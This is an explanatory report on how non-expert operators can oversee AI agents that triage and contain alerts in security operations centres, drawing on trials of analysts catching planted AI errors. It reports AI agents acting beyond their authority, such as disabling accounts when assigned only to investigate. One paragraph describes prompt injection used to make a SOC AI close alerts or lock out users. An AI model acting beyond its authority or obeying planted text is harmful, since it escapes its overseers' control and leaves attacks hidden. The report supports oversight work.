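# Human oversight of AI-run security operations centres when the operator is not an expert

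## Security operations centres, the AI in them and the non-expert operator

A security operations centre (SOC) is a team and the tools it uses to monitor an organisation's computers, networks and accounts for attacks and respond to them. Some organisations staff their own SOC, and others pay an outside provider. Until recently, software collected the evidence and raised alarms, and people did most of the judging. AI systems now do a growing share of it. They sort and investigate alarms, and in some organisations they disconnect machines from the network without prior human approval.

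A non-expert operator is someone who is responsible for supervising the AI in a security operations centre (SOC) but cannot carry out a security investigation independently. They may have no security training. How well they can supervise the AI depends on what they can see, what records exist and what they can stop or reverse.

### One alert from start to finish

Suppose that at 9:40 one evening a spreadsheet on a bookkeeper's laptop starts a command-line program, which then connects to a server on the internet. Malware often arrives this way, but some ordinary accounting add-ins behave the same way.

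By now the laptop has produced telemetry, the logs and measurements that computers, networks and applications send to the SOC. Endpoint detection and response (EDR) is software on each computer that records what runs there and can also act on the machine, such as by cutting its network connection. A security information and event management system (SIEM) gathers logs from across the organisation, including those from EDR, into one searchable store. Both compare incoming records with detection rules. Here the laptop's records match a rule about spreadsheets that start command-line programs, which triggers an alert, a notice that some activity may be an attack.

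The next step is triage, which means deciding which alerts are real, which are harmless and which need investigation. *Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers* (Habibzadeh, Feizi and Ebrahimi Atani, 2025) describes the usual division of labour. Junior analysts in Tier 1 do the triage and pass complicated cases to Tier 2, while the most experienced analysts, in Tier 3, handle major incidents and proactively search for attacks.

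The SOC investigates mostly by querying the SIEM. It checks whether this add-in has run before, whether other laptops contacted the same server, and whether the bookkeeper's account signed in from an unusual location an hour later. If the answers suggest a compromise, the SOC moves to containment: it isolates the laptop, disables the account or blocks the traffic. Many SOCs script this step with a security orchestration, automation and response (SOAR) platform, which runs a prepared list of actions, called a playbook, across several tools. During recovery, someone wipes the laptop, resets the password, restores the files and reconnects the machine. Mistaken containment also requires recovery, but someone must first notice the mistake.

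Nearly all alerts are harmless. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) cites a measurement from one large SOC in which only about 0.01% of daily alerts, or one in ten thousand, were linked to a true attack. At that rate, a tool that misjudges 1% of harmless alerts raises about a hundred false alarms for each alert linked to an attack. A tool that closes every alert as harmless is right 99.99% of the time, so an operator learns almost nothing from an overall accuracy figure.

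The volume of alerts also wears analysts out. Ndichu and colleagues describe how they cope by muting whole classes of alert or reading only those with a high severity score. Dropzone AI, a company that sells AI for investigating alerts, says 55% are never investigated, according to ITPro's *Security leaders are embracing AI in the SOC*. The company has a commercial interest in a high figure, but the problem is real, and it is the main reason SOCs want AI.

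### Playbooks and agents

SOCs automated a lot of work before language models. However, *Agentic AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) points out that SOAR platforms automate the response but not the reasoning that leads to it. A person writes the playbook in advance. For example, a playbook might isolate a machine and open a ticket whenever EDR reports a certain kind of program with high severity. The same trigger produces the same steps every time, and anyone can read the whole procedure before it runs.

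An AI agent chooses its own steps. It is built around a large language model, the technology behind chatbots. *The Evolution of Agentic AI in Cybersecurity* (2025) distinguishes agents from chatbots by what surrounds the model, which in an agent includes planning, tools and a way to keep track of its work so far. An agent investigating the bookkeeper's alert might look up the server's address, find nothing, check the account's sign-ins, and then write a verdict. If a near-identical alert arrived the next day, it might search in another order and stop sooner. So the operator has no procedure to read beforehand, and can read what the agent did afterwards only if there is an audit log, meaning a record of what the AI saw, decided and did, kept where the AI cannot alter it.

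Triage depends heavily on which searches the agent picks. In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) replayed four days of recorded company activity, including a staged attack, through a working SIEM. Five common agent designs each triaged the same 1,247 of the resulting alerts, 225 of which were attack-related. The best design missed 40.4% of the attack alerts and the worst missed 70.2%.

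When an agent's searches returned no records, four of the five designs dismissed at least 88% of the attack alerts. The agents often closed cases because a search came back empty, although an empty result shows only that one particular search found nothing. Having an agent check its own work made the results worse. On review, one design corrected 16 wrong verdicts but changed 79 right ones to wrong.

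The same researchers then built a design in which one agent gives a verdict, a second argues against it, and a third decides between them. The design requires stronger evidence to close an alert than to escalate it. It missed 3.1% of attack alerts and sent 18.4% of all alerts to human analysts. However, 220 of the 225 attack alerts came from two web-server rules that never fired on harmless activity in the sample. With hindsight, a one-line script that escalated every alert from those two rules would have missed five attack alerts, against about seven for the new design. Since such a simple script would have done better, the 3.1% is less impressive than it looks, and the failure of the five ordinary designs is more worrying.

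### How often AI acts without asking

A SOC's setup determines whether an agent needs a person's approval before acting on its verdict. Under approve-first, often called "human in the loop" in the industry, the AI proposes an action and waits for a person to approve it. Under act-then-review, or "human on the loop", the AI acts at once and a person can inspect, stop or reverse the action.

A SOC can automate some actions and require human approval for others. *SENTINEL-RL* (2026), a design for AI in a SOC, automates work that only reads data, requires a person's sign-off for any configuration change, and blocks irreversible actions until someone approves them. Aaron Bugal of the security company Sophos described a looser arrangement to PCQuest, in which some reversible precautions, such as stopping a user from opening new sessions, can start before the investigation ends.

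In late 2026, agents mostly do triage and investigation. The SANS Institute, a security training organisation, surveyed 536 security and IT professionals and found that incident investigation was the most common use of AI, at 47%, with automated incident response at 39% (Bromiley, 2026, *2026 SANS AI Survey Insights*). In a separate SANS survey of 444 practitioners, 79% used AI or machine-learning tools, but only 36% had made them part of a defined workflow (Crowley, 2026, *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights*).

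Vendors report faster change. Strike48, which sells SOC agents, found them in 74% of the SOCs it polled, up from 36% in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Most SecOps Leaders Are Changing the L1 Role as Agent Use Grows*. But the May figure, in Strike48's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2026), came from 100 respondents and counted agents in production for a single use case, so part of the increase may be due to the change of question. ExtraHop, another vendor, found that people still have to resolve 68% of threat detections, according to ITPro's *Two-thirds of cyber threats still require manual resolution*.

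Two further sources on AI acting without approval are vendor surveys. One is Darktrace's *The State of AI Cybersecurity 2026* (2026). The other is a report by the company Kai, which Campus Technology's *AI Attacks Push Organizations Toward Autonomous Cybersecurity Defense* (2026) summarises. Help Net Security's *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (2026) covers a wider survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers about AI agents in general.

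| Source | What counted as acting without approval | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Bromiley | AI for security runs with very little oversight | 7% of AI users |
| Darktrace | AI takes some remediation actions in the SOC independently | 14% |
| Infosecurity Magazine, on Strike48 | SOC agents act with high or full autonomy | 30% |
| Help Net Security | Would let an agent run a security investigation or change live systems unchecked | about 30% |
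| Campus Technology, on Kai | Automated remediation without approval, in a report largely about software vulnerabilities | 32% |

The SANS figure is the closest to independent evidence, although one vendor sponsored the survey and its lead author works for another. Much of the spread in the figures probably comes from differences in wording. Together, they suggest that between one in fourteen and one in three organisations let AI make changes on its own, and that requiring a person's approval is still more common. In Darktrace's survey, 70% of respondents said their SOC worked this way. Darktrace also found that 18% of chief information security officers reported independent action by AI, compared with 9% of threat analysts. The company suspects that executives overestimate how advanced their systems are, but the two groups may also work at different organisations.

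However, questions about remediation do not cover closing an alert, which is also an action and often the last one anyone takes on it. Sophos, which runs detection and response for more than 60,000 customers, says that autonomous functions review, resolve and close over half of its cases. An organisation whose AI closes most alerts alone could still truthfully answer that a person approves every containment.

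### Three kinds of non-expert operator

The IT generalist in a small firm looks after the laptops, printers and email, and also handles security because nobody else is there to do it. This person knows things that no SOC tool records, such as that payroll runs on the last Thursday of the month, the bookkeeper installed a new add-in on Monday, and the old server in the cupboard controls the door locks. They can judge whether an activity fits the business and what isolating a machine would break, but not whether a command line is malicious or whether an agent that ran four searches should have run ten. Little of the survey evidence covers these generalists. Strike48's later survey, for example, included only organisations with 200 or more employees.

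A new analyst has roughly the opposite strengths and weaknesses. They can use the SIEM, open the records an agent cites and check that those records exist and support the verdict. But they have not seen enough investigations to sense what is missing from one, and in a large organisation they have probably never met the bookkeeper.

Even so, 42% of the leaders in Strike48's later survey are retraining entry-level (Tier 1) analysts to oversee agents. Overseeing agents takes judgement, which analysts have traditionally learned by doing the triage that the agents now do. In a survey by the vendor Swimlane, cited by Infosecurity Magazine, 24% of SOC analysts felt the technology had limited their ability to build skills. Crowley describes the resulting risk as "confident, well-formatted output that no one has the expertise to challenge".

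The customer of a managed provider may be an office manager or a company director. Round-the-clock monitoring is among the functions that organisations most commonly outsource, according to Crowley, and a smaller organisation may outsource all of it. This operator sees only what the provider passes on and whatever stops working in the office. They can judge the effect on the business and whether the provider answers the phone. They cannot see the alerts that the provider's AI closed unless the contract provides for it, and even with access they could not tell a good closure from a bad one. They can still ask who checks the closures. Bugal recommends that people review completed investigations during the first 90 to 180 days of a deployment, and a customer needs no security training to ask for the results.

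### Four events an AI can cause

An AI can contain something harmless, for example by isolating the bookkeeper's laptop over an add-in that was genuine. This is a false positive (harmless activity judged malicious) that the AI has acted on, and it gets noticed because the bookkeeper cannot run payroll and calls someone. *SENTINEL-RL* gives a more serious example, the quarantine of the main DNS server, which turns names into network addresses. Without it, much of a company's software cannot find the systems it connects to. People notice these disruptions, but the cause is not obvious to them. The bookkeeper sees a laptop with no internet, and the IT generalist may spend an hour on the router before thinking of the SOC.

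An AI can also close a real attack as harmless, which is called a false negative. The ticket is marked "resolved", the attacker carries on, and nobody has a reason to call. In ExtraHop's survey, nearly 15% of organisations failed to recognise a ransomware attack until the ransom demand arrived. This figure covers misses from any cause, not only AI errors.

*From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (Thurner, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 25 SOC practitioners from 17 organisations. The practitioners said their concern was shifting from false positives towards attacks missed because people rely too heavily on a language model. This tendency to accept an automated judgement and miss its errors is called automation bias. Few organisations measure its effect, and only 25% of Bromiley's respondents track the share of real threats that their AI catches.

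Defenders of AI triage reasonably reply that nobody was reading many of these alerts before. An AI that examines all of them and gets some wrong could still catch more attacks than a tired team that examines half. However, anyone who searches the queue later can see which alerts nobody read, whereas a wrongly closed alert is harder to spot because it has a verdict and often a persuasive paragraph of reasons.

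An attacker can manipulate the AI, for instance through prompt injection, which means planting text in material the AI reads so that the AI treats it as an instruction. Thurner and colleagues left attack techniques of this kind off the list of risks they put to their interviewees, but the interviewees kept raising them. An attacker who wants to stay hidden will try to get the AI to close the alert, which leaves no obvious sign if it succeeds. An attacker who wants disruption will try to get the AI to lock out legitimate users. This is as noticeable as any other wrongful containment and looks much the same from the outside.

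Finally, an AI can act outside its authority, such as when an agent assigned only to investigate also disables an account. People notice if the action breaks something they use, but they probably won't notice if the agent only reads files it wasn't authorised to read.

The available figures cover company AI agents in general, not SOC agents specifically. Salt Labs, the research arm of a security vendor, surveyed more than 380 professionals. According to ITPro's *AI agents have a mind of their own*, about half had confirmed or suspected at least one unauthorised action by an agent in the past year. Only 12.5% could consistently trace everything their agents had done from instruction to outcome, and only 17.5% could automatically stop an agent that misbehaved. People also overrate what they can see. In the survey that Help Net Security covered, 84% claimed visibility into how AI accesses their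 data and systems, but only 49% said they could audit every action an agent takes.

An operator who waits for complaints will hear only about events that people notice, so looking for the others has to be part of someone's job.

### Supervision as a job

*Symbiotic Human–AI Collaboration For Augmented Cybersecurity Operations*, a paper by the French researchers Yaich, Balondrade and colleagues, divides SOC work into 29 functions. Thirteen concern observability (turning telemetry into a picture of what is happening), eleven concern steerability (decisions and actions), and five concern evolvability (learning afterwards). None of the 29 covers supervising AI agents, so the paper proposes a thirtieth, "Agent Collaboration and Oversight". It includes monitoring what agents recommend, challenging flawed conclusions, adjusting the agents' settings and stepping in when a situation is ambiguous.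 For a Tier 1 analyst, it may mean reviewing and approving the triage or containment that an agent proposes.

The researchers have yet to test their framework in a working SOC. It also assumes that the operator is an analyst, since a non-expert lacks the expertise to challenge a flawed conclusion about a command line. A non-expert's job has to be smaller, limited to detecting, understanding and resolving.

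Detecting means noticing that the AI has done something wrong, even when nobody has complained. Understanding means finding out what the AI did, to which machine or account, and on what evidence, well enough to explain it to an expert over the phone. Resolving means first stopping further harm, for example by switching the AI to detect-only mode, in which it keeps watching and reporting but cannot change anything. The operator then uses the undo function, if there is one, to return the affected system to its state before the AI's action, and passes any remaining problems to someone who can investigate them.

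## Microsoft's phishing triage trial and the mistakes analysts miss

Phishing emails are meant to trick people into giving up a password, paying a fake invoice or opening malware. Many organisations ask staff to report suspicious emails. Most of the reported emails are harmless, but someone in the SOC has to decide whether each one is malicious. Microsoft sells an AI agent for this work, the Phishing Triage Agent. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) tested how professional analysts perform with and without it.

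The trial assigned analysts to groups at random, which separates the effect of the AI from differences between the analysts. Bono also planted mistakes in the agent's verdicts, so the results show which of an AI's mistakes people notice.

### How the trial worked

Bono started with 93 emails that Microsoft employees had reported. Expert graders judged 11 of them malicious and 82 harmless. The agent scored 100% on both precision (the share of the emails it called malicious that really were) and recall (the share of the malicious emails that it caught), so there were no mistakes for the analysts to find.

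So Bono created 15 incorrect verdicts himself. He made ten false negatives by taking malicious emails, changing the agent's verdict to harmless and attaching the agent's explanation for a similar email that really was harmless. A fake Microsoft 365 message, for example, got the explanation for a genuine one. He made five false positives by giving harmless emails a malicious verdict and the explanation for a similar malicious email. He checked that nothing in the substituted explanations obviously contradicted the emails.

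Each of the 167 analysts judged 25 emails, of which five were malicious. The agent's verdict was wrong on one malicious email and one harmless one, giving it a precision and recall of 80%. According to Bono, this is close to what Microsoft measures on large random samples.

The 52 analysts in the control group saw the emails in random order, with no mention of AI. The 56 in the "aware" group first saw the five emails the agent had classified as malicious, then the 20 it had classified as harmless, each with a verdict and a short explanation. They also learned that about 80% of the agent's malicious verdicts and 95% of its harmless verdicts were correct. The 59 in the "blind" group saw the emails in the same order as the aware group but didn't know that an AI had sorted them.

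Pay depended on speed and accuracy combined, and ranged from $35 for an honest attempt to $85 for the top tenth of participants. Participants earned four points for correctly identifying a malicious email and one point for correctly identifying a harmless one.

### What the analysts missed

The aware group made these errors, compared with the control group, which judged the emails without AI:

| Email and the agent's verdict | Aware group wrong | Control group wrong |
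|---|---|---|
| Malicious, agent correct | 12% | 18% |
| Harmless, agent correct | 14% | 35% |
| Harmless, agent called it malicious | 54% | 48% |
| Malicious, agent called it harmless | 46% | 17% |

The last row matters most. Each analyst saw one planted false negative, so about 26 of the 56 aware analysts accepted it as harmless, while about 9 of the 52 control analysts made the same mistake unaided. A gap that large would rarely arise by chance.

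Without AI, analysts wrongly flagged 35% of ordinary harmless emails, but seeing a correct "harmless" verdict from the agent cut this to 14%. Analysts' willingness to believe the agent probably explains both this improvement and their failure to catch its mistakes.

For false positives, however, the aware group did not differ significantly from the control group. It wrongly confirmed 54% of them, while the control group, working without AI, judged 48% of the same emails malicious. Aware analysts also spent about 50% longer on malicious emails than the control group. Bono concludes that they were not rubber-stamping the agent's malicious verdicts. That may be right, but one planted error per analyst is little evidence. A rough 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 13 percentage points fewer errors in the aware group to 25 more, so the trial cannot rule out a substantial effect.

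*Trusting the Tool* (2026) describes how automation bias leads people to make errors of commission, where they follow wrong advice, and errors of omission, where they miss a problem the system did not flag. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites evidence of both errors in settings such as aviation, and of automation bias in AI-assisted medical diagnosis. It adds that the size of the effect seems to depend on the task, the interface and who is accountable. In the phishing trial, the clear increase was in missed attacks.

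However, the agent's verdict may not explain the whole gap. The planted false negative was among the last 20 emails that aware analysts read, and the other 19 were harmless. The control group read the emails in random order, so the false negative could come at any point, and one email in five was malicious. Someone who has just read ten harmless emails in a row may stop looking carefully whether or not an AI is involved. A comparison with the blind group, which had the aware group's order without the verdicts, could have settled this, but the paper compares only the aware and control groups on the planted errors.

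Some of the deference was also reasonable. An analyst who accepted a verdict of "harmless" without checking it would score 0.95 points on average, compared with 0.2 for calling the email malicious, and would save time. SOC analysts with a long queue and a tool that is usually right have much the same incentive.

### The case for not checking

Microsoft's product already closes emails that the agent judges harmless, so analysts see only the rest. Bono, who works for Microsoft, calls this the "resolve-benign" protocol and argues for keeping it. He reasons that analysts scrutinise malicious verdicts properly but tend to agree with harmless ones, so reviewing those takes a lot of time for little benefit.

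With this arrangement, analysts found 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute as the control group, and their F1 score, a combined measure of precision and recall, was 77% higher. These figures apply when the agent makes no mistakes, as on the original 93 emails. When the agent's precision and recall are 80%, analysts find about five times as many malicious emails per minute as the control group, and their F1 score is 48% higher. Most of the gain in speed comes from analysts not reading the emails the agent closed.

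Bono also says the productivity gain comes without a loss of protection, which is harder to accept. Average recall was 70% with the less accurate agent and 79% in the control group. After adjusting for experience, he estimates a drop of four points. This drop is not statistically significant, but that does not show that recall was unchanged. In one of his research questions, he gives three points either way as an example of an acceptable change, and his estimate falls outside that range.

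The trial also suggests that review brings substantial benefit. Aware analysts accepted 46% of the planted false negatives but caught the other 54%, despite seeing a wrong verdict and a plausible explanation for it. Whether review is worth the time depends on how long it takes and how much harm a missed attack does.

### A thousand reported emails

Suppose staff report 1,000 emails, of which 120 are malicious, about the same share as in Bono's original 93. An agent with 80% precision and recall flags 120 emails, 96 of them malicious and 24 harmless. It closes the other 880, of which 24 are malicious.

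The time per email comes from the trial, but the unit in the paper's table needs correcting. The table gives the aware group's times as 2.8 seconds for a malicious email, 1.8 seconds for a harmless one and 50.5 seconds for the "full corpus". Five emails at 2.8 and 20 at 1.8 add up to 50, so the figures make sense only as minutes per email and minutes per 25-email queue. The control group's figures, 1.9, 2.4 and 56.9, add up the same way.

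The calculation below assumes that in all three cases analysts review every email the agent flags, taking 2.8 minutes for each. Reviewing a closed email is assumed to take 1.8 minutes when the analyst can see the agent's verdict and 2.4 minutes when the verdict is hidden. Analysts who can't see the verdict are assumed to make errors at the control group's rates.

| Review of closed emails | Malicious emails caught, of 120 | Agent's misses caught, of 24 | Harmless emails wrongly flagged | Analyst hours |
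|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84 | 0 | 13 | 5.6 |
| All, verdicts shown | 97 | 13 | 133 | 32.0 |
| 10% sample, verdicts hidden | 86 | 2 | 43 | 9.1 |

For comparison, analysts reading all 1,000 emails without AI would take 39 hours and wrongly flag about 310 harmless ones. They would catch between 95 and 99 malicious emails, depending on which of the paper's control-group figures one uses.

These numbers support Bono's view on where analysts should spend most of their time. An analyst reviewing flagged emails confirms about 15 malicious ones an hour, while reviewing all the closed emails takes two hours for each malicious one found. Spending two hours may still be reasonable to catch a phishing email that could let an attacker into the payroll system. A small organisation with few reports might sensibly review all of them.

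Reviewers find only two of the agent's misses in the 10% sample, so sampling is a poor way to catch attacks, but it is useful for measuring how often the agent misses them. With no review, the organisation never learns this rate. Full review with the agent's verdicts shown overestimates how many attacks the agent catches, because reviewers overlook nearly half of its misses. If the agent caught 80% of malicious emails, the estimate would be about 88% with verdicts shown and about 83% with them hidden.

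One sample of 88 emails is too small for a reliable estimate. It contains two or three malicious emails on average, and the reviewer would find none about one time in eight. Reviewers would find about 20 over ten batches of 1,000, which is enough to notice if the agent started missing twice as many.

This analysis assumes that the trial's rates hold in real work, and some of them are probably too optimistic. Bono made his false negatives from emails that the agent had identified correctly. The attacks an agent really misses are likely to be subtler, and people will miss more of them too. On the other hand, the agent's explanation for a real mistake may contain visible errors, whereas Bono removed obvious contradictions from his.

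The hours may also be too low, because the trial's analysts had screenshots and lists of links ready and a financial reason to hurry. Microsoft says a harmless report can take up to 30 minutes to review, according to Petri's *Microsoft Defender XDR Gets New AI Features to Enhance SOC Operations*. At 30 minutes each, reviewing the sample would take 44 hours, and reviewing every closed email would take 440.

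### How to hide the verdict

In a verdict-hidden sample, someone other than the reviewer picks closed emails at random and passes on each message with its links and attachments, but without the agent's verdict or explanation. The reviewer records a judgement before it is compared with the agent's, and an expert settles any disagreements. *Trusting the Tool* notes that asking people to decide before they see the AI's recommendation is an established way to reduce over-reliance, but Bono's trial did not test it as a way to audit closed emails.

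The expert is essential because people working without AI flag so many harmless emails. At the control group's rates, a reviewer would flag about 32 of the 88 sampled emails, and only two of those would be malicious. If the organisation counted all 32 as the agent's mistakes, it would badly underrate the agent. Showing the reviewer the agent's verdict after they have answered might remove some false alarms, as correct verdicts did in the trial. But the reviewer might also drop a correct suspicion, so their first judgement has to stay on record.

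A non-expert operator can run most of this process. They can draw the sample, hide the verdicts, count the disagreements and ask the bookkeeper whether she was expecting an invoice from that supplier. But someone with more skill has to judge the emails, and a small organisation may have to pay an outside analyst for a few hours.

The operator can also submit disabled copies of known phishing emails and count how many the agent closes. This test requires no expertise in judging emails, because the operator already knows that these are phishing. However, results on old attacks may be a poor guide to how the agent handles new ones.

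In Microsoft's current product, the operator can filter incidents to find those the agent handled, but the incident page shows the agent's verdict, so whoever prepares the sample has to copy the emails out first. Microsoft's 2026 documentation calls the same agent the Security Alert Triage Agent. In a preview version, it also triages some alerts about accounts and cloud systems, including alerts for password spraying, in which an attacker tries a few common passwords on many accounts. It closes the alerts it judges to be false alarms. The phishing trial did not measure how well analysts catch the agent's mistakes on these alerts, which are much harder for a non-expert to judge than an email.

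### Earlier trials with less experienced people

Bono's subjects were professional security analysts, although 109 of the 167 had three years' experience or less. Microsoft had previously tested a different product, the AI assistant Copilot, on people closer to the non-expert operator.

*Randomized Controlled Trial for Copilot for Security* (Edelman, Bono and colleagues, 2024) tested 149 security novices and 147 professionals. Half of each group had access to Copilot. Participants investigated two simulated attacks, one using ransomware and the other a hijacked email account. They answered questions about the attackers' scripts, the incident and the right response, and wrote a summary.

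The AI assistant raised novices' average score on the questions by 35%, from 7.15 to 9.67 out of 15. Professionals improved by only 7%, from 9.07 to 9.74. With the assistant, novices scored nearly as well as professionals. Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that the tasks matched the assistant's abilities more closely than real work would.

The researchers describe no planted errors, so the study cannot show whether novices would notice a wrong answer. The grading of the summaries might even have hidden mistakes. Participants could paste in the assistant's summary, and an AI grader counted how many of 15 key facts each submission contained. The researchers did not ask the grader to look for unsupported claims, so an invented event would not have reduced the content score.

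Novices with the assistant also felt more in control and much less inadequate than those without it. They thought it had saved them 38 minutes on average, but the novices without it took only about five minutes longer, partly because many of them gave up. Since those with the assistant misjudged how much it had helped, there is little reason to expect them to be better at judging when it was wrong.

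Bono and Xu (2024), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Security Copilot for IT Administrators*, recruited freelancers to manage accounts and devices in a simulated small organisation, which is close to the work of an IT generalist. About half of the 181 participants had a year or less of experience managing devices. The assistant raised accuracy by about 35%. Less experienced participants seemed to gain more, but the difference was not statistically significant.

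Most of the improvement came from finding and summarising information. People with the assistant averaged 2.01 correct answers on four multiple-choice questions about what particular policy settings would do, and those without it averaged 1.80. This difference could be due to chance. An operator deciding whether to approve an AI's action has to answer questions much like these. Bono and Xu describe no planted errors either.

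*Bridging Expertise Gaps* (Tariq, Singh and colleagues, 2025) is a smaller study but more relevant to non-expert operators, because none of its participants was a professional security analyst. Thirty-four people judged emails and 24 judged records of network traffic, first alone and then with a chatbot, or in some cases in the reverse order. The chatbot reduced false positives on the emails and false negatives on the network records. But people accepted its suggestions more readily when they sounded confident, whether or not they were right, and confident wrong answers could make people's errors worse.

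That is weak evidence about today's tools and operators, because each person judged only two or three items with help, the models were Llama 2 and GPT-4, and most participants held doctorates. Still, it suggests that confident wrong advice is a danger, and the Microsoft trials with novices and administrators did not test that.

### Why people stop checking

The SOC practitioners whom Thurner and colleagues interviewed rated over-reliance the most serious of five risks from language models. Most blamed human factors more than the technology, and a few admitted that they did not always check the AI's output.

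The practitioners named seven causes. Analysts with little expertise trust automated suggestions more than senior colleagues do. Constant use weakens analysts' ability to check independently, and as their trust in the AI grows, they gradually stop questioning it. Time pressure tempts them to accept the AI's answer as a shortcut, while burnout and fatigue leave them with less energy to question it. A language model can give a coherent explanation for a wrong answer. People who share a decision with an AI also feel less responsible for it.

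Bono's trial included time pressure and persuasive wrong explanations, but it lasted less than an hour for most people, too short for habits to form. One SOC manager in the interviews said that people at work come to trust the model, skip one review because it is easier, and then skip more, until the model is making decisions that nobody noticed handing over. If that is typical, the share of missed attacks that analysts accept could rise well above 46% after months of use. But the interviews record opinions, mostly from Western Europeans who already used language models, and do not measure how often this happens.

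Most of the practitioners wanted language models to err on the side of false positives and leave the final check to people, which at least means someone reviews the doubtful cases. However, analysts in the phishing trial confirmed about half of the planted false positives, so human review would not remove all the extra false alarms. Confirming a false alarm does little harm if it only deletes a newsletter, but much more if it disables an account.

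The practitioners interviewed generally saw language models as most useful to junior staff, yet some argued that only experts can reliably spot the models' errors. Both could be true, because the AI is right most of the time and so raises a novice's average score even if the novice misses the few cases where it is wrong. No study described here has tested non-experts and experts on the same planted errors. Thurner and colleagues propose a similar study comparing junior and senior analysts under time pressure, while varying the explanations, sources and confidence levels the AI displays.

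Seniority may not be the right measure of expertise. In the phishing trial, analysts with less than a year's experience had recall eight to nine points higher than the others. Bono suggests this may be because junior staff spend more of their day on reported emails. Knowledge of the business also helps. One interviewee's model kept misclassifying nightly backups as data theft, an error that an IT generalist who had set up the backups would recognise immediately.

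Explanations from the AI may not help analysts catch its mistakes. Many practitioners wanted to see its reasoning and sources, but others warned that the sources are not always reliable and that plausible reasoning can support a wrong verdict. Research cited in *Trusting the Tool* suggests that explanations can increase over-reliance, but can reduce it when checking the AI's answer is easier than working out the answer alone. A non-expert who cannot work out the answer alone therefore needs evidence that is easy to check, such as a backup schedule that matches the time of the alert.

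## A student-staffed university centre and evidence that can be checked

*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent that analysts hardly used until its reports included evidence they could check at a glance. The researchers spent 14 months in the SOC of a large university, where 10 to 20 students worked at any one time alongside two full-time analysts and two managers. Two doctoral students joined as Tier 1 analysts, learned the job and built the agent to take over its most repetitive work.

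For the last four months, other analysts could use the agent if they wished. The researchers studied 108 tickets (the SOC's records of individual alerts) and compared the agent's draft report on each with the report the analyst filed. Most of the SOC's analysts were students, but managers gave access only to analysts they considered experienced, all with at least six months in the job, so that wrong output was less likely to go unnoticed. Six people used the agent, and three of them handled 100 of the 108 tickets.

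### From ticket to draft report

A typical alert at this SOC fires when a device on the university network contacts an address belonging to Cloudflare's tunnel service, which lets people outside a network reach a machine inside it. Attackers use these tunnels, but students also use them for their own projects.

The analyst gives the agent the ticket number, and the agent retrieves the ticket. It looks up the outside address in threat intelligence services, which collect reports of malicious addresses. It then searches the SIEM to find which internal address made the connection. The network lends addresses to devices temporarily, so the agent checks the lease records to find which device had that address at the time. Finally, it looks up the device's owner and drafts a report with a verdict, a recommendation and the supporting evidence.

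Each search uses the result of the one before, so an early mistake affects the later ones. If the agent checks the lease for the wrong hour, for example, it may name the wrong student. An analyst can trace the mistake because the interface shows and saves every query with its raw response. The draft also follows the format analysts already used, so they know where to look for each piece of evidence.

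### What read-only access prevents

The agent can only call functions from a fixed list, and software checks that each request has the right form before running it. The functions only read data, so the agent cannot isolate a machine, disable an account or close a ticket. A run that goes wrong wastes an investigation but leaves the SOC's systems unchanged.

Read-only access suits a non-expert operator because it works even if nobody notices the agent's mistake. But it limits only the harm the agent can do directly, so a person could still follow the agent's advice and dismiss a real attack. It also does little for privacy, since this agent can find out who owns a device, and every lookup in an outside service reveals which address the SOC is investigating. The researchers ran the language model on a computer inside the SOC to avoid sending names and internal addresses to an AI company.

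Checking a request's form catches only crude mistakes. On one ticket, the agent sent an IP address to a tool that accepts only domain names, and the request failed visibly. But a search that covers the wrong hour goes through because its form is correct.

The system also stops any run that exceeds its time limit and reports it as failed. Without that label, an operator could mistake an unfinished investigation for one that found nothing.

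### What the analysts kept

Analysts reused at least part of the agent's text on 91% of tickets, and on 35 of the 108 they used it more or less word for word. They were less willing to accept its judgement, keeping its verdict on 67% of tickets and its recommendation on 69%. The verdicts compare as follows:

| Agent's verdict | Analyst closed as benign | Analyst left uncertain | Analyst closed as malicious |
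|---|---|---|---|
| Benign (38) | 38 | 0 | 0 |
| Uncertain (40) | 26 | 12 | 2 |
| Malicious (30) | 7 | 1 | 22 |

Analysts changed 36 verdicts, 34 of them to a less serious one. Local knowledge explains many of these changes. Of the 26 uncertain alerts that analysts closed as benign, 15 were Cloudflare tunnels, which are ordinary on a network where students run their own devices.

Analysts accepted all 38 of the agent's benign verdicts. These may all have been right, since most alerts are harmless, but reusing a report is not evidence that it is correct, because an analyst who believes a wrong report will reuse it just as readily. There was no control group, and nobody independently reinvestigated the tickets.

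Banstola and colleagues think their observations ease the concern that analysts trust AI too much, because these analysts read the drafts and corrected them. However, almost all the corrections were to alarms the agent had raised. In Bono's phishing trial, analysts had the most trouble with attacks the agent had labelled harmless, and the university study has no known case of that kind. Banstola and colleagues also note that the analysts were using an unofficial tool at their own risk, and might be less careful with one management had approved.

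Analysts deleted the agent's stated uncertainty from the reports on 26 tickets that they closed as benign. They may have been right to overrule the agent, but anyone who reads only the filed report will not know that it was uncertain. Keeping the agent's original verdict beside the analyst's would solve this and let a non-expert operator pick out the overruled cases for an expert to review.

The time savings are uncertain too. The researchers estimate that the three heaviest users saved 30% to 50% of their time per ticket, but they had only the analysts' own estimates of how long manual work took. One analyst's median time with the agent was 7.6 minutes, against an estimated 15 by hand. Another analyst's median was 20.6 minutes, against estimates of 8 minutes by hand for a routine ticket and 20 to 30 for a complex one. The recorded times include interruptions, which makes the savings look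 smaller. But analysts chose which tickets to give the agent, and may have picked the ones it handled well.

### What a screenshot proves

At first, the agent reported the results of its lookups as text. In more than four weeks, analysts used it on only three tickets, and one analyst insisted on repeating the lookups by hand. The researchers then added software that opens the page behind each lookup and attaches a screenshot to the report.

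By the last four weeks of the study, analysts were using the agent on nearly half of all tickets. The median similarity between the agent's draft and the filed report was 50% before the change and 96.7% after it. An analyst who writes a new report about the same incident would score 50%, because the names and addresses still match. Three tickets are too few for a reliable comparison, and the researchers also improved the report's layout in July. Still, the timing and the analysts' comments suggest screenshots were a large part of the reason.

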